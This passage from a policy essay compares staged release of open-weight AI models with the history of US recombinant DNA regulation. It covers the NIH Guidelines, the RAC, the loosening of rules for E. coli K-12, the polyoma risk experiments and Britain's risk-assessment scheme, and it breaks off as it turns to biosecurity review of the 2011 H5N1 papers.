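Developers can also release a model gradually. In August, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It postponed publishing the weights while it completed safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company had good reason to be careful, since GLM-5.3 had scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model, so the delay lasted at most about two months. In the example above, a two-month delay would be long enough if repairs took two months, but if they took twelve, five-sixths of the flaws would still be open.

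A developer could instead give defenders early access to a model and publish its weights once they had fixed, say, 70% of the serious flaws it had found, or once another open model matched it. This would shorten the delay when repairs went quickly and prevent the developer from withholding the model long after the reason for doing so had gone. Someone other than the developer would need to count the repairs, because a company that wanted to publish early could overcount them. The scheme would not suit capabilities that help people make biological weapons, because there may be no quick repair for that threat.

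MIRI suggests investing in ways for outside researchers to do essential safety work on advanced models without holding the weights. That could meet much of the research need, but the developer could still cut off a researcher whose findings it disliked. It also would not help a hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers.

Governments may also limit how openly developers can release their models. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers might have to hold back their best hacking models, and a capability withheld by American companies could stay out of open models for more than six months.

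## How the recombinant DNA rules were loosened

Release rules for AI are only a few years old, so we have little experience of how well they work over time. The US rules for recombinant DNA date from 1976. Scientists asked for them before anyone had been harmed, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made them strict, and within six years NIH had exempted most of the experiments they covered. Public records show who proposed and who approved nearly every change.

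### From a pause to a set of rules

In a typical experiment of the time, a researcher used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, and joined in DNA from another organism. The researcher then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA whenever it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The fear was that an escaped bacterium could spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from a cancer-causing virus.

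Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was one of the first people to hold back. In 1971 his laboratory was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after asking others for their views. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes how the worry then spread. Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975 and made most of the early decisions about the rules.

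In 1973 a scientific conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. Berg and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. In July their committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee could not enforce this, but its members promised to defer the same experiments. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

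Berg chose the roughly 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the US, who came to that meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for a statement proposed by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over."

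Berg called a vote on the organizers' full document. Only four or five people opposed it, including Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of recombinant DNA, who objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The next day, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the document as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The RAC, then made up entirely of scientists, agreed on its own proposal that December. Fredrickson had the authority to issue it immediately but decided to hold a public hearing first. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls hearing that the committee's chairman came back from the telephone with drooping shoulders to tell the others.

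At the hearing, in February 1976, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that escaped organisms could not be controlled, whereas people could at least stop making a chemical such as DDT. Supporters of withholding AI models now say much the same about open weights. The ethicist Daniel Callahan asked who should bear the burden of proof and said the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers" rather than the researchers, according to notes in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

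The final rules followed Callahan's approach. Singer explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that containment was to start high and change only when substantial relevant information supported the change. Fredrickson put further questions to the RAC in April and issued the NIH Guidelines on June 23, 1976. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced.

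### Physical and biological containment

The Guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. The first, physical containment, had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with standard precautions. P2 limited who could enter, banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and required safety cabinets for work likely to spray droplets into the air. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward so that organisms would not drift out. P4 laboratories had airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through built-in gloves, and the US had only a few.

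Biological containment meant using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, combined *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, with plasmids that could not spread by themselves. For EK2, scientists weakened the strain, the plasmid or both until the foreign DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times. EK3 required tests showing the same result in animals, including humans or other primates.

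Suppose a worker swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria. At the highest survival rate allowed, the foreign DNA would survive in about one in 100,000 such accidents (1,000 ÷ 100,000,000). The physical barriers were meant to make the accident less likely.

Each type of experiment needed a particular combination of P and EK levels. The strictest rules for *E. coli* applied to "shotgun" experiments with primate DNA, in which researchers cloned a mixture of fragments without knowing what most of them did. These experiments needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so in practice only the few P4 laboratories could do them. Shotgun experiments with bird DNA needed P3 with EK2. Researchers could drop one level on either scale if they purified the desired fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes.

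The Guidelines prohibited researchers from using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, cloning genes for potent toxins, or deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. They also prohibited growing more than 10 liters of a culture known to make a harmful product unless the RAC made an exception.

### One agency as funder and overseer

The RAC debated in public and voted, but its votes were only advice to the NIH director, who made the decision. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes local biosafety committees as the other part of the system. Each university doing this research had one to check its laboratories.

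NIH was also the main funder of the research it oversaw. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. His objection is similar to the one against letting AI developers approve their own models, though NIH had no product to sell.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters points out that researchers obeyed because they could lose their grants, that the committee met in public and published its records, and that Fredrickson let it work independently. Much of this depended on Fredrickson, who estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978. Walters still sees good theoretical reasons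 to separate funding from oversight in future.

### Thirty months without a revision

The 1976 Guidelines called for a review at least once a year but did not set out how to change them. Fredrickson had wanted to avoid the formal procedures of a regulatory agency because he thought they would make it harder to respond to new information. But the omission drew critics' attention to how NIH would change and administer the rules, and the Guidelines were, in his words, "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

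According to Fredrickson, the NIH rules clearly needed revision within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection. The rules were also a long, detailed code in which any mistake needed a formal correction, whereas the British had set a few minimum requirements and let the rest develop case by case. NIH staff could not make even minor changes to the rules, and researchers needed NIH's approval before altering a project already under way. Scientists were partly responsible for this, because they had not wanted local committees second-guessing their experiments.

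The RAC began revising the Guidelines in January 1977 and published a draft in September. Fredrickson held a two-day hearing in December, followed by more meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978, NIH published a second draft, 136 pages long with its explanations. NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The chief lawyer of NIH's parent department, Health, Education and Welfare, held another hearing in September. NIH issued the new Guidelines on December 22, 1978, nearly two years after the RAC had begun.

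Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued in May 1977 to stop all recombinant DNA research, and a second lawsuit sought to block one of NIH's own risk experiments. NIH had issued the Guidelines before completing the environmental impact statement that federal law requires for some government actions. In March 1978, the judge in the second case refused to stop the experiment, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences.

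Walters thinks the lack of a procedure for revising the first rules was a bigger problem than their strictness, because any proposed revision could look like a violation of a permanent code. Even so, Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC delayed the field by a total of two or three years at most.

The 1978 version of the rules lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least dangerous. It also let anyone propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The committee discussed the proposal and any comments in public, then voted, and the director published a final decision. The classified threshold for AI models has no comparable public step.

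Talbot's description of the procedure mentions no minimum amount of evidence for a proposal. The procedure guaranteed that outsiders could see and challenge the case for a change, but the quality of that case depended on the people making it and on the committee.

The committee's membership also changed. It had added two non-scientists in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The new Guidelines expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. On December 29 the department named 14 new members, more than half of a full committee. Six of them were not biologists, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The department's secretary also took over the power to appoint members from the NIH director, whom the committee advised.

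Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not understand the science. He came to support the change when he saw that it eased political tensions, with help from the new chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton. The broader committee didn't stop the loosening. Talbot lists 13 published sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982, about one every three months. That doesn't prove lay members made loosening easier, because the new procedure arrived at the same time.

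### From lower containment to exemption

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used *E. coli* K-12, so the rules for that strain mattered most. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for some of these experiments. Many researchers using the strain now only had to notify their local committee instead of sending NIH the details of their work. In November NIH lowered containment for more host organisms and changed the notification rules again.

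The next proposal came from representatives of the local committees, who wrote to the RAC. The RAC voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines, and NIH published the change on July 1, 1981. The people asking for the exemption had supervised the work and knew it well, but they would also have much less paperwork if it passed.

In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal from the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to go further by turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code, lowering containment for most remaining experiments and abolishing all penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 call to defer experiments, helped organize Asilomar, and said at the 1976 hearing that the Guidelines suited the hazard. His change of mind is better evidence than the same opinion from a lifelong opponent of the rules, but as a researcher who had to follow them, he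 also stood to benefit from loosening them.

The RAC sent the proposal to a working group, which rejected the voluntary code but suggested dropping the detailed rules about who sat on local committees. Baltimore offered a compromise in September. The RAC amended it and published a version that removed the ban on certain experiments but still advised against cloning toxin genes or drug resistance traits in organisms that did not already have them.

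Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, then proposed an alternative that would keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still require advance review of certain experiments by NIH or a local committee. In February 1982 the RAC chose her version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH published it on April 21.

Accounts differ on who made the final decision. Johnson names NIH's acting director, but Talbot, an NIH official, writes that the power had passed in June 1981 to the director of one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. By then, NIH apparently considered rule changes routine enough to delegate.

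The table follows the rules for cloning foreign DNA in *E. coli* K-12.

| Date | Containment required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists asked to defer two kinds of experiment and weigh others carefully | None, a voluntary request |
| June 1976 | From P1 with EK1 for some bacterial DNA to P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, for mixed primate DNA | NIH, with checks by local committees |
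| December 1978 | Lower for most experiments, none for the least dangerous | NIH, with more responsibility for local committees |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some experiments | Often only notice to the local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower levels extended to more host organisms | Further changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Exempt from the Guidelines | None required by the Guidelines |
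| April 1982 | Still exempt | Other, riskier work still needs local or NIH review |

In the 2002 version of the NIH Guidelines, the exemption excluded some K-12 experiments and applied only if the bacteria contained no plasmids able to transfer themselves to other bacteria. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research* (January 2026) still includes the exemption, except for DNA from microbes in the two most dangerous risk groups.

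Walters writes that by about 1982, local institutions were handling what little oversight remained for ordinary laboratory work. The 1978 Guidelines had required each local committee to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. But each university's committee still oversaw that university's own researchers, so as NIH withdrew, much of the system came to depend on institutions checking themselves.

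Fogleman (1987) notes in *Regulating Science* that loosening the rules also tended to make the public more suspicious that scientists were hiding dangers out of self-interest or because of lucrative deals with industry. Publishing each change let people check who had proposed it, but it could not remove the interests of those involved.

### Enforcement without a law

Congress never turned the Guidelines into law. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the rules to all recombinant DNA research, including private work. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills, with proposals ranging from a total moratorium to licenses for laboratories and researchers. Many scientists lobbied against them. One bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required anyone not covered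 by the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, but it also failed.

Several cities and states acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the matter. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a community worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. This is a small but encouraging precedent for a public panel on AI risk, although the board was reviewing a standard that experts had already written.

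In January 1980, NIH added a voluntary section for private companies to the Guidelines. Companies could register their experiments and biosafety committees with NIH and have it certify new host organisms, and NIH promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Companies also asked permission to grow cultures of more than 10 liters, for example to make human insulin, and NIH approved these requests on the RAC's advice. To review them, the RAC had to consider whether to close parts of its meetings. Voluntary compliance seems to have worked fairly well, partly because companies could read the rules before deciding whether to take part.

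NIH could punish violations in the research it did fund. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA techniques without authorization to try to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. Fredrickson appointed a committee of NIH employees to investigate, rather than asking the RAC to act as a court. The committee found that Cline had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. Fredrickson accepted the penalties it recommended, which affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of getting new ones for three years.

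Losing grants could badly damage an academic career, so the Guidelines had force without a statute. But NIH acted only after Cline had treated the patients, and the threat would have meant little to a company that took no federal money. The Baltimore–Campbell proposal, which the RAC discussed the following April, would have removed even the funding penalty.

### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC

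The RAC outlasted most of the rules it had been set up to write. In November 1982, a presidential commission on bioethics suggested adapting the committee to oversee gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. The RAC gradually agreed to review such experiments one by one. A working group under Walters had written its questions for researchers by mid-1985. Scientists at NIH carried out the first authorized human gene transfer in 1990.

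The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviewed these trials, and had gained considerable expertise by the early 1990s. In July 1996 Harold Varmus, then NIH director, proposed abolishing the RAC. NIH received 71 written comments from scientists, companies, patient groups and others (NIH 1997). One argument for keeping the committee was that it reviewed trials in public, while the FDA reviewed them in private. In November Varmus instead proposed keeping the RAC but cutting it from 25 members to 15, adding regular conferences on gene therapy policy, and preserving public access to information about trials (NIH 1996).

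In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The RAC continued to discuss gene therapy until 2019, when NIH ended the committee's role in reviewing individual trials and replaced it with one that advises on new biotechnologies more generally. The FDA still reviews each trial, and NIH's Guidelines require approval from a local biosafety committee before a trial begins.

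## Whether the evidence justified the loosening

By 1981, when NIH exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, researchers knew far more about the strain than they had in 1976. They had good evidence that it would not start an epidemic, but less evidence about whether it could pass foreign genes to hardier bacteria or harm the person handling it. The exemption also covered experiments that carried those risks.

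### What the experts at Falmouth agreed on

The scientists who wrote the 1976 rules could not rule out that foreign DNA would turn K-12 into a germ that spread from person to person. In June 1977 about 50 scientists, including Sydney Brenner and experts on gut bacteria and epidemics, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider that risk. NIH sponsored the meeting, and Sherwood Gorbach, an infectious disease specialist at Tufts University, chaired it.

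Fredrickson traces K-12 to a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world had already grown it for decades. In feeding tests, it usually disappeared from volunteers' guts within days. Researchers had also tried to make it dangerous by giving it genes from *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, but had failed to produce a working pathogen.

General biology supported the same conclusion. An essay published that February, The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, argued that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species can cause disease, and that doing so requires several distinct abilities, which a random piece of DNA is unlikely to supply all at once. Some specialists were persuaded before the meeting. By early June, Curtiss (1977), a RAC member who had supported the 1974 pause, had come to regard K-12 experiments as harmless.

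Gorbach wrote to Fredrickson on July 14 that the participants unanimously agreed inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Ten days later *The New York Times* ran an article headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All" (cited in Susan Wright, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, 2016). The meeting's papers, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with Escherichia coli K12*, came out in May 1978, so the public had the conclusion about ten months before most of the data.

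The agreement was also narrower than it sounded. A strain that cannot cause an epidemic might still make one laboratory worker ill or pass its plasmid to an ordinary gut bacterium that survives much better. That summer, some participants told Fredrickson the meeting had reached no consensus on such transfers.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. At Falmouth, experts had agreed unanimously only that foreign DNA could not make the weakened K-12 strain cause epidemics. In October 1977, one of the scientists behind the 1974 appeal wrote a letter opposing a House bill to regulate the research. He wrote that experts were almost unanimous that foreign DNA could not make the strain infectious at all, or even able to live in people.

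A draft statement against legislation, written on behalf of the scientists who had made the 1974 appeal, added that more than 250 investigations using the technique had caused no known harm. This was evidence of safety, but it could not rule out a rare accident. Even if any harm would have been noticed, 250 harmless investigations are consistent with a risk of up to about 1.2% per investigation, at 95% confidence.

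### The polyoma experiments

A group at NIH led by the virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test. They wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumor virus could infect an animal with that virus. They chose polyoma, which is not known to harm people but can cause tumors in newborn rodents. It also infects mice easily, so mice would be a sensitive test of whether the cloned DNA could escape from bacteria and start an infection. One of the lawsuits against NIH had tried to stop this experiment.

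Polyoma's genes sit on a closed loop of DNA. To clone them, the researchers cut the loop open and joined it to either a plasmid or the DNA of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. A mouse cell could not easily restore the original loop from a single copy of the polyoma genome, because plasmid or lambda DNA was attached at both ends. The researchers also made constructs with two copies end to end. A cell could recombine the matching sequences in these constructs and release one complete viral genome, so they were the harder test of safety.

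The researchers gave mice the cloned material by mouth and by injection. Single copies did not infect them. Injected double copies were at least 10 million times less infectious than the virus.

For comparison, the group also tested viral DNA that had never been in bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that this DNA was already 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice by injection. The table shows both sets of results.

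| Material | Animals and route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact viral DNA | Mice, injected | Typical infective dose of 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms |
| Intact viral DNA | Mice, fed microgram amounts | No infections |
| Viral DNA cut at one point | Mice, injected | About five times less infectious than intact DNA |
| Intact viral DNA | Newborn hamsters, injected | Tumors in about 10% |
| Viral DNA cut in the early region | Newborn hamsters, injected | Tumors in 50% |
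| One viral copy joined to plasmid or lambda DNA | Mice | Not infectious |
| Two viral copies joined to plasmid or lambda DNA | Mice, injected | At least 10 million times less infectious than the virus |

The feeding result is reassuring because swallowing is a likely kind of laboratory accident. Mice that ate a microgram stayed uninfected, though that is 1,000 to 10,000 times the dose that infected mice by injection. The results also made the strictest rules look odd, because putting the viral genome into bacteria made it much less infectious, so a scientist needed less protection from the clone than from the virus. In the terms used earlier for AI models, cloning polyoma seemed to add almost no marginal risk of infection for anyone already working with the virus.

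The hamster results are harder to dismiss. Cutting the viral DNA made it less infectious in mice but about five times more likely to cause tumors in hamsters. Cloning a virus normally involves cutting its DNA, so a test for infection could miss a risk of cancer.

Later experiments confirmed that the two effects could occur separately. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* (1980), plasmids carrying the whole polyoma genome gave rat cells in culture the properties of tumor cells. *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half of the early gene region is oncogenic* reported that plasmid DNA with only part of the genome caused tumors in newborn hamsters. That part lies to one side of the cut that had raised the tumor rate in 1979. This may explain the earlier result, because the cut left the tumor-causing part intact but made it harder for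 the virus to reproduce and kill the cell.

None of this shows that bacteria carrying polyoma DNA were likely to give anyone cancer. The researchers injected large amounts of purified DNA into newborn animals. In *Tumorigenic activity of polyoma virus and SV40 DNAs in newborn rodents* (1984), Bouchard, Gelinas and colleagues used 0.2 to 2 micrograms. Polyoma's genome is about 5,300 base pairs, so even 0.2 micrograms contains roughly 35 billion copies. A worker who swallowed 1,000 bacteria with 100 plasmids each would take in 100,000 copies. Bouchard and colleagues also found that common plasmids, including pBR322, strongly inhibited tumors when injected with the viral DNA.

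The polyoma experiments could not show what would happen if gut bacteria made a hormone or a toxin, because that harm needs no infectious virus. The 1979 work also used weakened EK2 hosts, whereas the later exemption covered ordinary K-12.

In *Nature* in December 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks. A Harvard microbiologist on the RAC cited their article in a letter to Fredrickson that month and argued that the polyoma results pointed toward danger. His argument went too far, because the results were reassuring about infection by mouth and gave only weak evidence about cancer. Neither Falmouth nor the polyoma work, however, had settled how often plasmids moved into other bacteria.

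### Survival and the vote to exempt K-12

The Harvard microbiologist objected to a RAC vote in September 1979 to exempt K-12 experiments. He had read all the NIH-sponsored risk studies and thought most of them counted against the exemption.

His best evidence was about bacterial survival. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts, had found that weakened strains lasted longer in people than their designers had predicted. Other studies found that *E. coli* survived better than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. Levy's work on gene transfer had not yet covered anaerobes, which make up most gut bacteria. In August 1979 an NIH-sponsored conference had suggested testing survival and transfer with ordinary, undamaged *E. coli*, because a negative result would be more convincing, but nobody had done this by December.

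Another experiment supported loosening the rules. Researchers tried repeatedly to establish chi-1776, a weakened K-12 strain, in rats and mice raised without any bacteria. These animals should be easy to colonize because they have no resident microbes to compete with a new strain and their immune systems are underdeveloped. The strain did not take hold in any of them. But chi-1776 was much weaker than the ordinary K-12 that the RAC had voted to exempt.

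The best answer to the survival studies was that survival matters less if the surviving organism does no harm. Most foreign genes would give a gut bacterium neither an advantage nor a toxin. But the harm depends on the gene, and a blanket exemption for a host strain does not require checking each one. NIH partly addressed this by keeping restrictions on DNA from the most dangerous sources.

The letter also described how the RAC handled facts in December, when it considered a plan to clone pieces of the foot-and-mouth disease virus at a high-containment laboratory on Plum Island, New York, and ship them to Genentech in California. Experts told the members that the last US outbreak had been in 1929. They learned of a 1978 outbreak close to the Plum Island laboratory only after the vote, from Sheldon Krimsky, one of the lay members. This account comes from an opponent of the plan, but the complaint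 is serious because the committee's main job was to examine evidence.

### The British method

Britain took a more explicit approach. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, set up in 1976, included trade union representatives for laboratory workers as well as scientists. It adopted a scheme Brenner devised to trace, step by step, how an experiment could hurt someone. Cottam describes the scheme's three factors in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology*. Access is the probability that the organism colonizes a person's body. Expression is how much of the inserted gene's product it makes. Damage is the harm the product could do to the person's health.

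Assessors gave each factor a value of 1 or a negative power of ten, multiplied the three values, and used the product to choose the level of containment. The values below are illustrative.

| Experiment | Access | Expression | Damage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened strain, low output of a mildly harmful protein | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-12</sup> |
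| The same, but the strain survives 1,000 times better | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| The first experiment, altered for maximum output | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| The first experiment, with an almost harmless protein | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-18</sup> |

Brenner's scheme made it clear how a new finding would change the containment required. If Levy's results meant that a strain survived 1,000 times better than its designers had assumed, its access value would rise by the same factor, and the experiment might need stricter containment. If a protein turned out to be harmless, containment could be relaxed. The scheme assessed risk by what the gene would do, whereas the 1976 NIH rules relied mainly on where the DNA came from and treated an animal's DNA as more dangerous the closer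 its species was to humans.

But the scheme's numbers were often guesses. If each of the three factors is ten times too low, their product is 1,000 times too low. Multiplying them also works only if the assessor has thought of the right route to harm. According to current safety guidance from the University of York, the scheme is no longer sufficient and in many cases did not reliably indicate the containment needed, especially as genetic modifications became more complex.

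Britain also loosened its controls, which Taylor attributes in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* to worldwide experience with the technology. Taylor was secretary of the committee that succeeded the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, so this is the regulators' own view. When the government announced the change of committee in January 1984, a minister said the physical hazards "though real, are less than had been feared", according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*.

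### Experience or interests

Fredrickson and Walters think the American rules changed because scientists learned more. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters describes an increasingly interdisciplinary RAC revising the Guidelines in light of data from the research. Fredrickson complained that this took too long.

Wright rejects this account in *Molecular Politics*, a comparison of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982. She argues that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the dispute by pressing their interests, and that the technical problems stayed unresolved.

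She has good evidence that financial interests played a part. Her sources include a November 1976 newspaper report that drug companies wanted the US rules changed, and minutes of an October 1978 meeting between officials of NIH's parent department and the drug industry's trade association, two months before NIH issued its first major revision. Universities also had money at stake. Fornell (1977), in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, wrote from the University of Minnesota's patent office to a government patent lawyer about which of the competing bills in Congress deserved the office's efforts.

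Companies and universities had access to officials and a motive to seek looser rules, but that does not show that NIH would otherwise have kept the 1976 rules for K-12. Commercial interest also predated those rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early cloning experiment, published before Asilomar, both alarmed scientists about safety and encouraged entrepreneurs. NIH still adopted strict rules in 1976. Commercial pressure and the evidence both grew afterwards, so the timing alone can't show which explains the loosening.

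Wright's most specific charge is about how NIH designed its risk experiments. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows summarized it in a Grist column, based on an article in which Wright quotes the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting. Scientists at the meeting discussed which bacteria to use in a test with tumor virus DNA. One said that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but would be a political mistake. Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". They settled on weakened bacteria.

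The published experiments support the charge about weakened bacteria. The 1976 rules required weakened hosts for much of this work, so it made sense to test what the rules allowed. A test with a dangerous pathogen would have revealed little about K-12. But ordinary K-12 or a healthy gut strain would have been a stricter and still reasonable test, and the participants' stated reasons were partly about avoiding regulation. Tests on weakened strains can support work with those strains, but they give much less support for dropping the requirement to use them.

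The column reports that the bacteria gave some animals tumors, but it wrongly says that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. Israel and colleagues reported tumors in hamsters in the *Journal of Virology* in March 1979, and found that cut DNA caused more of them. Those tumors came from purified viral DNA rather than bacteria, but the group also published hamster tests of cloned polyoma DNA in *Science* that September. Anyone who read the journals could find evidence against the simplest version of NIH's message.

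At a 1979 press conference, by Meadows' account, NIH announced that "this form of research is perfectly safe". That was too simple, since the polyoma experiments had tested one virus in weakened hosts. Wright therefore has good reason to argue that officials and scientists overstated the consensus. Her argument is weaker if she means that the evidence had little to do with the outcome, because Falmouth, the feeding tests and the polyoma results all made an epidemic from K-12 much less plausible than it had seemed in 1975.

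### Learning or erosion

The exemption has been in force for more than 40 years without a known disaster. This is good evidence about the risk of K-12 but weak evidence that the decision was careful. Suppose that in 1981 an expert thought it equally likely that the exemption was completely safe or that it carried a 10% chance of disaster. After decades without a disaster, the expert should raise the probability that it was completely safe from 50% to only about 53%, because even a reckless decision with a 10% chance of disaster turns out well nine times out of ten.

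A better way to judge the decision is to look at how NIH made it. A rule changed because of what people learned should meet four conditions that one weakened by pressure or habit would probably fail.

**The question and the pass mark are set before the result is known.** NIH partly met this condition. The scientists fixed the polyoma question before they had any data, and the answer could have embarrassed them. But NIH never specified how much information counted as "substantial", or how large a reduction each result would justify. The survival limit for EK2 strains was a real pass mark, but when strains survived longer in people than predicted, supporters of the exemption argued that survival mattered less than the rules had assumed. They may have been right, but they changed the criterion after seeing the results.

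**People without a stake in the answer should help choose the experiments.** NIH did poorly by this standard. In the 1976 discussion of weakened bacteria, its own scientists chose a test partly for its political effect. The Falmouth meeting did better because many of its experts did not depend on cloning for their careers. The British group included union members who represented the people most exposed to an accident, although Britain also relaxed its rules.

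The public procedure adopted in 1978 gave dissenters a hearing, and they may have had some effect. In September 1979 the RAC approved an exemption that would have ended even the requirement to register exempt experiments with local committees. NIH kept the notices to those committees in the change it adopted in January 1980, and the full exemption came only 18 months later. Participants who objected to the public account of the Falmouth meeting had less success, because the broad claim of unanimity had already reached the newspapers and Congress.

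**The rule can tighten again.** Under the 1978 procedure, anyone could propose restoring a restriction. But NIH did not say what finding would justify doing so, and the exemption made such a finding less likely, because it is hard to count unregistered experiments or connect an illness to one of them. A short notice to the local committee would have preserved a record of these experiments with little effort from researchers. Britain kept more of its ability to tighten the rules. Its 1989 regulations ended advance notice for low-risk industrial work, but they also made voluntary controls on releasing modified organisms legally binding and required at least 90 days' notice before each release.

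By these standards, the 1978 reductions look mostly like learning. NIH took account of what infection experts knew and kept enough oversight to notice a mistake. NIH was probably right about the danger when it granted the 1981 exemption, but the exemption went beyond what the experiments had tested, and NIH gave up information that could have shown whether the decision was wrong.

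## How biosecurity reviewers decided what could be published

Nobody can undo publication, so reviewers of dual-use papers have less room for error than NIH had with its recombinant DNA rules, which it could have tightened again. The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to advise it on dual-use research. It appointed outside experts in fields such as microbiology, public health and security. The NIH office that ran the RAC also ran the NSABB, and both bodies could only give advice.

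### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people, often fatally, but rarely spreads between them. Scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals until 2011, when two NIH-funded research groups showed that it could in ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans.

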